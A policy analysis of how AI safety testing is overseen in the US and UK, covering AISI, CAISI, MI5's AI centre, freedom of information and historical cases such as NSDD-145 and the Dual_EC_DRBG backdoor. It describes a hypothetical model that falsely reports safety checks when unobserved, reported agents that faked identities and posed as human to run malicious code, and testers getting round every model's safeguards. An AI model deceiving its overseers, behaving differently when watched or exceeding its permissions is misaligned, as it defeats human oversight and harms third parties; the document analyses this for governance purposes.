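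Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael presented model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He feared that this would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place among the leaders and the reported charter's reference to civil liberties weaken this concern somewhat. So does Trump's promise to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), though consultation doesn't give those groups access to test results.

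Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more attention and money, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the technology industry. Either outcome would be hard to trace, because an informal arrangement need not leave a written order that an auditor or a committee could ask to see.

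Law enforcement is also becoming more closely tied to Clayton's group. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which is its main point of contact with the group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. When the task force asks, prosecutors and other department staff should notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This could stop two offices from interfering with each other's cases against the same company. It could also let political appointees learn of a case against a favoured company early enough to discourage it. The memorandum setting up the task force names misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies as the danger to guard against.

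Democrats in Congress have objected to the Force's weak legal footing. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, Hindustan Times reported, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just publicity. In authorizing the Force, Congress could specify what it must report and to whom. Without authorization, Trump can change the group's duties or disband it at any time.

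## What Parliament and the public can see in Britain

Parliament has never passed a law setting up AISI, just as Congress has not authorized the Super Intelligence Force. The institute is a unit inside a government department and has no legal powers of its own, so it can't make a company hand over a model. No statute requires it to publish its findings or report to Parliament. People outside government learn about its work from what it publishes and from the ministers who answer for it.

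MI5's powers and Parliament's right to examine the agency are both set out in legislation, but a committee of nine does most of the examining, largely in private. The difference between MI5's oversight and AISI's has mattered more since October 2026, when MI5 announced an AI centre that draws on AISI's expertise, because a finding about a dangerous model may now go through either body or both.

### AISI's department and its select committees

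AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told the House of Lords that AISI would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. That office combines 10 Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and his ministers.

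It is less clear which committee of MPs now examines AISI. Select committees usually cover one department each, and until September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Chi Onwurah, covered AISI's department. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), the Commons was then due to limit that committee's remit to the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. A new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would lead on the enlarged business department. Neither remit includes the Cabinet Office, which normally answers to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, so that committee formally has the strongest claim to examine AISI.

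Other committees have done more of the questioning on AI. The Business and Trade Committee questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 8 July (transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026), and its successor published a report on AI safety in November. Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which gives that committee a reason to keep calling him.

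Onwurah has also continued to press ministers. In a letter published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She asked for a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it, but MPs were due to cut her committee's remit on 14 September.

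Her committee has not kept strictly to its new remit. In October, the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) criticized the government's plans for digital services across all departments. The government's response also shows how easily ministers can disappoint a committee. Despite several serious breaches, they declined to identify the public bodies that had not adopted basic practices for handling data.

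Many committees are interested in AISI, so it would probably receive attention after a major incident. Routine scrutiny is less likely, because it requires a committee with a settled responsibility for reviewing AISI's spending and results every year.

### Voluntary access and ministers' answers

Before AISI was renamed, the government promised to put it on a statutory footing. But the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, so the law might not have forced anyone to cooperate. AISI still depended on voluntary cooperation in November 2026, according to the Society's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

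Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

Anthropic withheld its latest model in September, and the response shows how the civilian route works when access fails. After the Financial Times reported it, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI endangered national security but could also help protect it, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

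A letter that AISI published the same month was more direct, stating that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The public therefore learned within weeks that Britain's testers had not seen an important model. But a newspaper had to raise the matter, and Davey's question produced less information than AISI's letter.

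MPs can also put written questions to ministers, who reply in public. In February 2026 one MP asked whether the government's methods for modelling the risks of advanced AI were adequate. Narayan answered 13 days later, beginning with an explanation of what AISI was for (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A question in March, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, was about how AISI learned of incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. The subject came up again in September, when Onwurah asked about incident reporting.

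Ministers can also direct the institute. Peter Kyle wrote to Onwurah in 2025 that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. A later minister could tell AISI to stop testing something or to stop publishing, much as the White House told CAISI in June 2026. British ministers have so far encouraged publication. They promised regular editions of AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

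The first edition gives MPs figures they can ask about. AI systems' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. AISI's staff found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, although the time needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

### How the ISC oversees the agencies

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC) has a legal duty to oversee the intelligence agencies. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates its nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition. The Commons then votes on the nominated MPs, and the Lords votes on the nominated peers. Ministers cannot be members, and the committee elects its own chair.

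The prime minister controls nominations to the committee, but its members have not always been compliant. In 2020 they elected Julian Lewis as chair over Chris Grayling, whom Boris Johnson was widely believed to prefer. Lewis held the post until Parliament dissolved in 2024, according to the Institute for Government.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) examines the policies, spending, administration and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The committee says it can require information from the bodies it oversees, except about current operations, which it can examine if ministers agree. The Act lets a senior minister withhold particular information, for example because it is too sensitive. Members work under the Official Secrets Act, so they can see secret material that other MPs can't, but they can't repeat it.

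The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) sends its reports to the prime minister before publishing them. Its *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023) explains that the agencies may then ask, on the prime minister's behalf, for the removal of passages that would damage their work, such as by revealing targets, methods or sources. The prime minister makes the final decision after consulting the committee. The committee must say when it has left something out, and it prints asterisks in place of the missing words. Readers can therefore see that a passage on AI is incomplete, but not whether the missing words concerned a foreign spy or a misaligned model.

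Governments can also delay a report. In 2017 the ISC began an inquiry into Russian influence on British votes. It expected to publish in March 2019, but the report came out only after the general election that December. According to the Institute for Government, the committee's conclusions seem to have caused the delay more than any need to protect secrets did.

The ISC has been short of resources too. In December 2025 its chair welcomed "first signs of action" on problems with its governance, resources and remit, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026) records that the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in April 2026 that his department had agreed to the increase in resources the committee wanted. The arrangement is awkward because the ISC oversees parts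 of the Cabinet Office but needs the department to agree to its budget.

### Security work in civilian departments

Beyond the three agencies, the ISC's remit depends on a memorandum of understanding with the prime minister that lists other bodies, so the committee has no general right to examine security work wherever the government does it. The committee and the prime minister can change the memorandum by agreement, without a new law.

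While the 2013 Act was going through Parliament, the government promised that the ISC would oversee "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security activities. Ministers have since given more of this work to units in policy departments without adding those units to the list of bodies the committee oversees. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2022 2023 Press Release* (2023) calls this an "erosion of oversight". The Intelligence and Security Committee (2021) said that ministers had refused it a role in two security bills, and that it had not forced the issue because the delay would have stopped the bills from passing. It instead published the changes it wanted in the memorandum.

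One missing body was the Investment Security Unit, which examines business deals for national security risks, according to Newswav's *Sunak rebuked as PMs ‘dodged Intelligence and Security Committee since 2014’*. The unit was then in the Cabinet Office, and Burnham moved it to the business department in July 2026. The ISC also complained in 2023 that no prime minister had met it since 2014.

AISI is also outside the ISC's oversight. The ISC's website lists eight bodies that it oversees, including two in the Cabinet Office: the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and the National Security Secretariat. AISI is not on the list. Its move to the Cabinet Office did not change this, because the memorandum covers named bodies, not whole departments. The ISC could still ask GCHQ or MI5 about their dealings with AISI.

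The government says ordinary select committees can provide the scrutiny. In December 2023 it told MPs that, under existing guidance, classification was not a reason to withhold material from them (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 5th December 2023*, 2023). However, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC, 2025) pointed out that the memorandum describes the ISC as the only committee with "regular access" to such information.

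Select committees are suited to overseeing most of AISI's work, since much of it is public or could be. They can also ask about its classified work, such as tests on chemical and biological weapons, but they depend on ministers to arrange secure access case by case. The ISC already has that access but has no right to examine AISI. Ministers could close this gap by adding AISI's classified work to the memorandum and leaving the rest to select committees.

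The ISC has recently handled papers from outside its usual remit. In 2026 it took on the job of deciding which documents about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington the government should withhold on security grounds. But this was a response to a scandal and did not create a permanent right to examine other departments.

### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for recorded information, and the body normally has 20 working days to reply. The Cabinet Office has to answer requests about AISI. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are outside the Act, so a journalist who asks them for a document has no legal right to it.

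Two exemptions protect security information that other public bodies hold:

- **Section 23** covers information that came from, or relates to, a list of security bodies. They include the three agencies, the National Crime Agency and the ISC itself. The exemption is absolute, which means that officials don't have to consider whether the public would benefit from disclosure.
- **Section 24** covers other information that has to stay private to safeguard national security. Officials must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure.

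Both sections can let officials refuse to say whether they hold the information. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, which has more to decide under section 24. A minister can also certify that the exemption applies, but the requester can challenge the certificate.

AISI is not on the section 23 list. If a journalist asked for the results of a test that AISI designed and ran by itself, the Cabinet Office would have to justify withholding them under section 24 or another exemption, such as the one for commercial interests. It might well succeed, particularly if the developer had shared the model in confidence. It could also refuse if finding the information would take staff more than 24 hours.

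Working with the intelligence agencies can make AISI's research harder to see without changing the institute's legal status. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so anything it gives AISI for a hacking test is exempt from disclosure under section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act, even when AISI, a civilian institute, holds it. Section 23 also covers information that "relates to" the agencies. Tribunals have read that phrase broadly, so the exemption could extend to some of AISI's own records of the joint work.

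### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

MI5 set up the AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, and CNA reported that it is housed at MI5's headquarters. Section 23 covers MI5 and two of the centre's three partners, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, but not the third, AISI.

The centre produces "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages, with public research and other evidence. According to UA.News, Ken McCallum wants the centre to keep agencies from giving ministers conflicting assessments and says the government will decide how to respond.

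A minister who gets four incompatible warnings in a week will probably welcome a single assessment, but a single assessment can hide useful disagreement. If AISI's researchers thought a model was likely to deceive its users and MI5's analysts thought it unlikely, they might agree on the word "possible", and the minister would not learn of the dispute. The centre has not stopped AISI from giving its own opinion. AISI wrote directly to Burnham in November, about six weeks after McCallum announced the centre.

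McCallum's speech is also relevant to the fear that security agencies will want the capabilities they assess. Rediff reported him as saying that the intelligence agencies' work with AISI partly meant "retaining the capability edge" over people who wish Britain harm. That aim gives the centre's host an interest in powerful AI as well as in the risks, though this need not distort the centre's assessments.

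MI5 can choose to publish some of the centre's work. The Security Service Act 1989 requires its director general to ensure that it discloses information only as far as its functions require, or for purposes such as preventing serious crime. This allows speeches and advice to the public. MI5's terrorism centre sets a national threat level that the government has published since 2006, although most of the evidence behind it stays secret.

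Going by press accounts of the speech, McCallum did not announce a public threat level for AI like the one for terrorism. A single level would also be less informative for AI than it is for terrorism. "Severe" could mean that criminals were using chatbots to write malicious software or that companies were losing control of their models, which would require quite different precautions.

### Following one finding through both bodies

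Suppose AISI gives an unreleased model 400 tasks. In 12 of them, the model falsely tells its human supervisor that it has done a safety check. When the testers make it obvious that they are watching, the false reports stop. The testers conclude that the model may deceive people when it thinks nobody is checking.

If the finding stays with AISI, its staff would presumably tell the developer and brief Narayan, and AISI could then publish it. If AISI also passes it to MI5's centre, analysts there could compare it with secret intelligence, perhaps a report that a foreign state is trying to steal the same model. Their assessment would be more useful to ministers than the test result alone, but fewer people could read it.

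| Who wants to know | AISI's finding | The MI5 centre's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Probably hears from the testers | Hears if MI5 decides to tell it |
| Ministers | Can ask AISI for the full results | Receive it if their work requires it |
| Most MPs | Can question ministers, who may refuse details | Ministers normally decline to comment |
| Select committees | Can call ministers and AISI staff | Cannot normally question MI5 |
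| ISC | No right to AISI's own records | Can require it, unless a minister withholds it |
| Journalists | Can request it from the Cabinet Office and appeal a refusal | No right to it from MI5, and an absolute exemption elsewhere |
| General public | Read what AISI publishes | May read a censored account in an ISC report |

Sharing the finding with MI5 would not by itself make AISI's results secret. AISI would keep its original records and could publish them, unless the test had relied on an agency's methods or intelligence. The ISC could also see the results through MI5, though it has no right to demand them from AISI.

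But no single committee has a right to follow the whole process. If the centre dismissed AISI's finding as unimportant, a select committee could question AISI about the test but would not know what MI5 had concluded. In 2013 the home secretary refused to let the home affairs committee question MI5's director general. The ISC could obtain the centre's reasoning but would need AISI's cooperation to find out whether AISI's researchers disagreed.

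In August 2026, a real case quickly became public through the civilian route when AISI disclosed the unauthorized actions of AI agents in its hacking tests. The agents ran on Anthropic's experimental Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website. The next day, Narayan publicly described "deliberate, deceptive actions" by the models and said the versions involved were not available to the public, according to The Indian Express.

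AISI named both companies' models, although it depends on them for access. But this case favours the civilian route, because the agents had approached real people and organizations outside the laboratory, who might have revealed the incident themselves. The invented finding above would be easier to keep private, because nobody outside AISI and the developer would have noticed anything.

### How AISI's letter to Burnham became public

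AISI's November letter to Burnham reached Parliament even faster. LBC reported that it arrived over a weekend and that on Monday 30 November he read from it to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other select committees. The chairs could question the prime minister about the advice in public.

Burnham also asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, says the government published it the same Monday, but the wording of the Downing Street statement suggests it may have done so the day after.

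Publishing the full letter let people compare it with the passages he had selected. LBC did not quote the letter's warning that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would work on much more powerful systems. The MPs who questioned him had to rely mainly on what he read aloud, but their committees can now consult the letter and call ministers to discuss it.

At the same hearing, Burnham announced that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In September he had abolished the committee that dealt with digital technology, and according to Research Agenda no other committee had a specific brief for science or technology. The new committee may help ministers coordinate their response to AISI's warnings. But Cabinet committees meet in private and the government does not normally publish their minutes, so Parliament will mostly learn of their decisions when ministers announce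 them.

WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted other countries to agree to a "Manchester compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He had good reason to publish this letter, because AISI's warning supported his case. A letter saying that his own government had ignored AISI's advice would be a harder test of the government's willingness to publish what AISI tells it.

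AISI's legal position would not have forced him to release either letter. If he had kept this one private, a journalist would first have had to find out that it existed. A request to the Cabinet Office on 1 December might have gone unanswered until the end of the month, and officials could have refused it on the ground that the letter was part of developing government policy or that national security required secrecy.

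## What happened when security agencies led in computing standards and biology

The NSA's role in AI testing and MI5's AI centre were both less than six months old in November 2026, too new to show how security leadership affects a field over time. Three older disputes have lasted long enough to judge. They concern setting standards for computers, choosing which microbes to study and organizing the response to a disease. This is routine work, so the disputes are closer to AI testing than the arms-control cases Nathan Sears studied. They can't show how often security leadership goes wrong, because people tend to document the arrangements they object to.

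A security agency took charge only in computing. In the other two cases, civilian bodies kept most of the work and treated it as a security matter, much as AISI does.

### NSDD-145 and civilian computers

On 17 September 1984, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the director of the NSA "national manager" for the security of government computers, with authority to "review and approve all standards". The directive covered classified information, which the NSA already protected, and unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. The National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department agency that later became NIST, was to issue the computer security standards that a steering group of senior officials approved.

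A second committee set the operating policies. An assistant secretary of defence chaired it, the NSA supplied staff for its secretariat, and defence and intelligence agencies held 12 of its 22 votes, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987).

Reagan's officials had a good case for involving the NSA in civilian computer security. The GAO surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable. Only five combined physical, technical and administrative safeguards. The NSA knew far more about protecting data than these agencies did. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step.

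But the NSA was an expert on foreign spies, and many of the people abusing civilian computers worked for the government. Surveys by the American Bar Association and the health department's inspector general pointed to insiders. NSDD-145 defined security as protection against interception, unauthorized electronic access and similar intelligence threats. A clerk who used her own password to send a benefit payment to her cousin would not easily fit that definition. The directive left existing rules on fraud and waste in place, so other officials still had to deal with such cases. British ministers made a similar argument in defense of dropping bias from AISI's work.

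In September 1985 an assistant secretary of defence assured Congress that the directive applied only to information affecting national security. Thirteen months later, in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter (1986), extended protection to any information whose loss could harm "other Federal Government interests". His examples included economic, financial, industrial and agricultural information. Agency heads would decide what counted as sensitive, but Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data worth paying for.

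Companies that sold access to news and legal databases feared that officials would restrict what they could offer. The House committee noted that some officials had recently shown interest in restricting or monitoring the use of two such services, LEXIS and NEXIS.

The directive therefore defined the danger narrowly but came to cover a wide range of information. It seems to have had little effect on the bureau's own work. James Burrows, who ran the bureau's computing institute, testified in October 1985 that the directive had done little harm to the institute's work on security and training. Kammer said in 1987 that the bureau and the NSA had worked well together.

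Banks used the Data Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data that the bureau had developed, and the NSA had said it would not recertify the method after 1988. A BankAmerica manager told Congress that this announcement had slowed work on securing electronic transfers.

The directive also weakened scrutiny. Dan Glickman, who chaired one of the House subcommittees involved, pointed out that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive. The health department's inspector general, who was leading a government-wide study of computer crime, said he had not seen the directive and had no part in writing it. A Treasury official replied that the review had lasted nearly a year and that every agency had been invited to its meetings.

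### How Congress took the job back

By February 1987 the GAO was more critical. In *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, Socolar (1987) told Congress on the GAO's behalf that the military had gained a "worrisome" degree of control over civilian information. He also warned that the National Bureau of Standards would need much more capability to take over the work.

The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the committees considering a computer security bill. The bill became law on 8 January 1988 as U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988). The table shows what changed for unclassified information.

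| | NSDD-145 | Computer Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on security standards | NSA director reviews and approves them | National Bureau of Standards writes them and the commerce secretary issues them |
| Main dangers | Interception, unauthorized access and other intelligence threats | Loss, unauthorized changes or disclosure, fraud and misuse |
| NSA's technical guidelines | Backed by its power of approval | Advisory |
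| Outside advice | Steering group seeks industry's views | Eight of the advisory board's 12 ordinary members come from outside the federal government |
| Presidential override | No separate provision | President must notify two committees of Congress and publish the decision |

The NSA had resisted losing this authority. A declassified CIA memo about an earlier version of the bill, *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, describes the NSA's strategy as delay "in the hope that time will run out". That version failed at the end of the previous Congress. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's history, *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the NSA admitted in a later memo that it had "engineered" NSDD-145.

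The contest continued after the law passed. In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum setting up a joint working group, and EPIC argues that this gave the NSA back some of the power Congress had taken away. NSA staff could object to NIST's research before it produced a standard, and if NIST then dropped the idea, nobody had to notify Congress. Officials at both agencies insisted that the NSA's role was still advisory.

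One standard from this period covered digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST first asked for proposals for the underlying technology in 1982 but didn't approve the standard until 1994, partly because of national security concerns and patent disputes. People could use the method to sign messages but not to encrypt them, which suited the National Security Agency because its job includes reading foreign communications.

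Executive Order 14409 closely parallels NSDD-145. It involves the same two agencies, a president again gave the NSA the leading role without a new law, and the order again defines the danger as something an attacker does to a computer. Congress took three years and four months to replace NSDD-145 with a statute. At that pace, it would replace the 2026 order in October 2029, when agencies would be testing very different models.

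Critics in the 1980s could read Poindexter's definition and show Congress how much it covered. The White House has kept its 2026 testing framework private, so outsiders can't check it for similar overreach. But NSDD-145 gave the NSA approval over standards for the whole government, while the 2026 order only lets the NSA's director label certain models, with no legal penalty attached. The NSA's advantage in expertise is also smaller this time, because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about AI.

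### The flawed random-number standard

The 1987 law gave NIST final authority, but NIST needed enough cryptographers of its own to use that authority well. It relied on the NSA instead when it approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers make these keys with random-number generators. A generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly calculates an output and a new state. Anyone who works out the state can predict later outputs, and so can often work out the keys.

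Dual_EC_DRBG calculates with points on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point on such a curve by a number, but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. The standard supplied two fixed points, P and Q. In each round the generator multiplies both by a secret number, r. It outputs most of the digits of r × Q and uses r × P to make its next state.

This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose the person who chose them made P equal to d × Q and kept d secret. That person could multiply an output, r × Q, by d to get r × P, which reveals the next state. A computer can recover the missing digits by trying all the possibilities.

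Ordinary numbers show how the trick works. Let Q be 5 and d be 7, so that P is 35. If r is 4, the generator releases 20 and keeps 140 secret, but someone who knows d can multiply 20 by 7 to get 140. Anyone could also find r here by dividing 20 by 5. The curve prevents this kind of division, so in the real system only someone who knows d has the shortcut.

The NSA supplied the points, and the standard did not explain how the agency had chosen them. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed that such a back door was possible, without claiming that anyone had built one. NIST left the generator in its standard.

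In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the back door might be real. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator, according to a timeline by NIST cryptographer John Kelsey (2015). Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret number, but users of a security standard should not have to trust its designer about that.

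#### What the 2014 review found

NIST asked its outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the committee recruited a panel of experts. Their report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, came out in July 2014. NIST acknowledged the experts' finding that weak procedures had let the generator into the standard despite known security concerns. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that NIST had too little in-house expertise in some areas and had trusted the NSA too much.

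Threatpost reported that one panel member, Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, also blamed informal record-keeping, the group dynamics of the team writing the standard, and an insular group of specialists who paid little attention to outside criticism. Those failings could occur in a purely civilian laboratory, but they made it easier for a bad NSA proposal to survive.

The committee recommended more involvement by academics and industry, more technical staff and a clearer relationship with the NSA, according to the summary in NIST (2014). NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to judge and reject that advice. A 2002 law required NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, so it could not stop asking. NIST (2015) responded to the recommendations the following February.

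This episode suggests that CAISI's place inside NIST is not enough to make it independent. NIST had legal authority over the random-number standard and still accepted a suspect design. If the NSA gave CAISI a hacking benchmark and said a score of 60 was the right threshold, CAISI would need people with the skill and clearances to test that claim, which is harder on its $10 million budget.

Dual_EC_DRBG could weaken any product that used it, whereas a badly chosen AI benchmark would mislead officials about which models were dangerous. Researchers outside government would also be less likely to notice the problem if the benchmark were classified. Shumow and Ferguson were able to find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the design. Even with the design public, NIST took about six years to act on what they had shown.

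### Biodefence grants after the anthrax attacks

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) then gave priority to research on microbes that attackers might use. NIAID is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. NIH belongs to the health department, so this change happened inside a civilian body.

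In *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (2005), Altman, Bassler and colleagues complained to the NIH's director that the policy was crowding out other microbiology. They objected to favouring projects of "high biodefense, but low public health significance" (quoted in The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus*, 2005). *Science* published the letter on 4 March 2005, with 758 signatories according to Miller's *Scientists*.

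Richard Ebright, the Rutgers University molecular biologist who organized the letter, had compared NIH grant records from before and after the change. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, support for research on bacteria such as anthrax, which are rare or absent in the United States, had increased fifteenfold since 2001. Grants for work on other bacteria had fallen by between 27% and 41%. UCSF (2005) reported that the larger fall was for model microorganisms with no link to biodefence. Biologists study these to learn how microbes work in general.

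The gains and losses may not have been similar in size, because that depends on the starting numbers as well as the percentages. For example, if NIAID had begun with 30 biodefence grants and 500 for model organisms, a fifteenfold increase in biodefence grants would add 420, and a 41% fall in model organism grants would remove 205.

Accounts also differ on the periods Ebright compared. California Healthline says he used four years before the change and four years after it, while Miller, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, describes the earlier period as five years. If the later period was only a little over four years, the number of grants would have fallen by nearly a fifth even at a constant annual rate. The 41% fall would then become a fall of about 28% in the average number of grants per year, and the 27% fall would become about 11%.

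NIAID rejected the letter's conclusions. Miller reported that its director called the figures misleading and that the institute claimed grants for research on bacteria and yeast had increased. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), published on 17 March, added that without the biodefence money NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in the 2003 financial year, and comparably less in later years. On this account, Congress had paid for biodefence on top of other research, so cancelling the programme would not have produced more grants for tuberculosis.

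NIAID's answer is strong on the total budget but does not fully settle the complaint. At one point the institute diverted $233 million from existing grants to help develop an anthrax vaccine, so some of the money did come from other work. New money can also draw researchers away. A laboratory that studies tuberculosis may switch to plague if plague funding is easier to get, and tuberculosis research will then shrink even if nobody cuts its budget. The signatories complained that scientists and institutions, as well as money, were leaving other fields.

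The signatories also had an interest in the outcome, since they had all received grants through two NIH review groups for bacteria and related microbes or had served on those groups. But Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 of NIH's own scientists soon made similar criticisms, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers of both protests.

NIAID's argument about extra money applies well to AI. Anyone who objects to AISI's security remit has to consider whether the Treasury would have given a broader institute the same budget, because the alternative might be a poorly funded civilian one. The danger of drawing people away from other work also applies, because few researchers know how to test advanced models. A new cybersecurity team could hire someone who would otherwise have studied misalignment, even if no minister ordered any change.

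The microbiologists described an unintended consequence of new priorities, whereas Peter Kyle excluded bias by name from AISI's work after it had mostly stopped publishing on the subject. Because NIH kept records of what it funded, Ebright could count grants and NIAID could dispute his count. Nobody outside government can make a similar count of AISI's or CAISI's unpublished tests, so a slow shift in their work could go unnoticed for longer.

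### Treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue

Around 2000, politicians and diplomats began to describe AIDS as a threat to armies and fragile states, as well as a health emergency. Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, assessed this change in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), using the same theory of securitization that scholars now apply to AI. He thought describing AIDS as a security threat could raise awareness and bring in more resources. For example, a finance minister who had ignored a health charity might listen to a general who was losing soldiers to the disease.

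Elbe weighed these gains against several costs. Security language could move the response away from civil society towards military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It could make international help depend on donors' national interests instead of concern for the sick. Governments could also prioritize soldiers and elites, because the state depends on them. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat could undo efforts to reduce fear of people who have it.

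Suppose a country has 50,000 people who need treatment and enough medicine for 10,000. A health ministry might start with the sickest patients, while a government worried about its own survival might start with the army. The security argument could still help civilians if it led donors to double the supply and some of the extra medicine reached them. Elbe did not think securitization theory could provide a way to decide which consideration should take priority.

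His article makes an ethical argument and does not measure how much money security language raised or how many patients it harmed. Simon Rushton doubted that the United Nations had ever fully treated HIV/AIDS as a security issue. Scholars often describe a Security Council resolution of 2000 as the decisive moment, but Rushton considered the resolution more subtle than they suggest and found that security had not become the UN's main way of discussing the disease. If he is right, any later increase in AIDS funding is weak evidence for what securitization can achieve.

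Elbe's worry about who gets protected first is the most relevant to AI. Executive Order 14409 prioritizes critical infrastructure, and NSPM-11 prioritizes national security agencies. These priorities are sensible if the aim is to protect the state, but neither document provides comparable help to a small clinic that buys an unreliable model, although its patients may be more exposed to harm.

His concern about civil society applies only partly to AI. The Super Intelligence Force gives senior posts to intelligence and defence officials, but AISI still publishes research and funds outside scientists. His points about stigma and patients' liberties apply less well, because testing a model does not require officials to single out sick people. A closer comparison would be a security agency that monitored people's conversations with chatbots to find attackers.

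Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, consider whether governments should reserve security measures for diseases that spread quickly. Such a rule would limit the use of emergency powers, but it would exclude HIV/AIDS, which kills slowly but in huge numbers. A similar rule for AI would cover cyberattacks and probably a model that copied itself across the internet, but it would exclude a gradual loss of human control, because people would hand over decisions one at a time without any obvious emergency.

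## Ways to combine secrecy with outside scrutiny

A government can keep a test secret and still let someone other than the testers check it. The Computer Security Act tried this by giving NIST, a civilian agency, the final say over the NSA, but NIST lacked the experts to use that power well. Some later proposals for AI would catch mistakes in secret tests, and others would require officials to publish more or would allow someone to act on a bad result.

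### A civilian chair with classified partners

In October 2024, before Trump returned to office, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that divided classified and unclassified testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute was to be developers' main contact and run voluntary, unclassified tests. These included tests of whether models could carry out malicious actions autonomously, which is part of the concern about loss of control. The NSA was to develop classified tests of how much models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to lead on nuclear risks.

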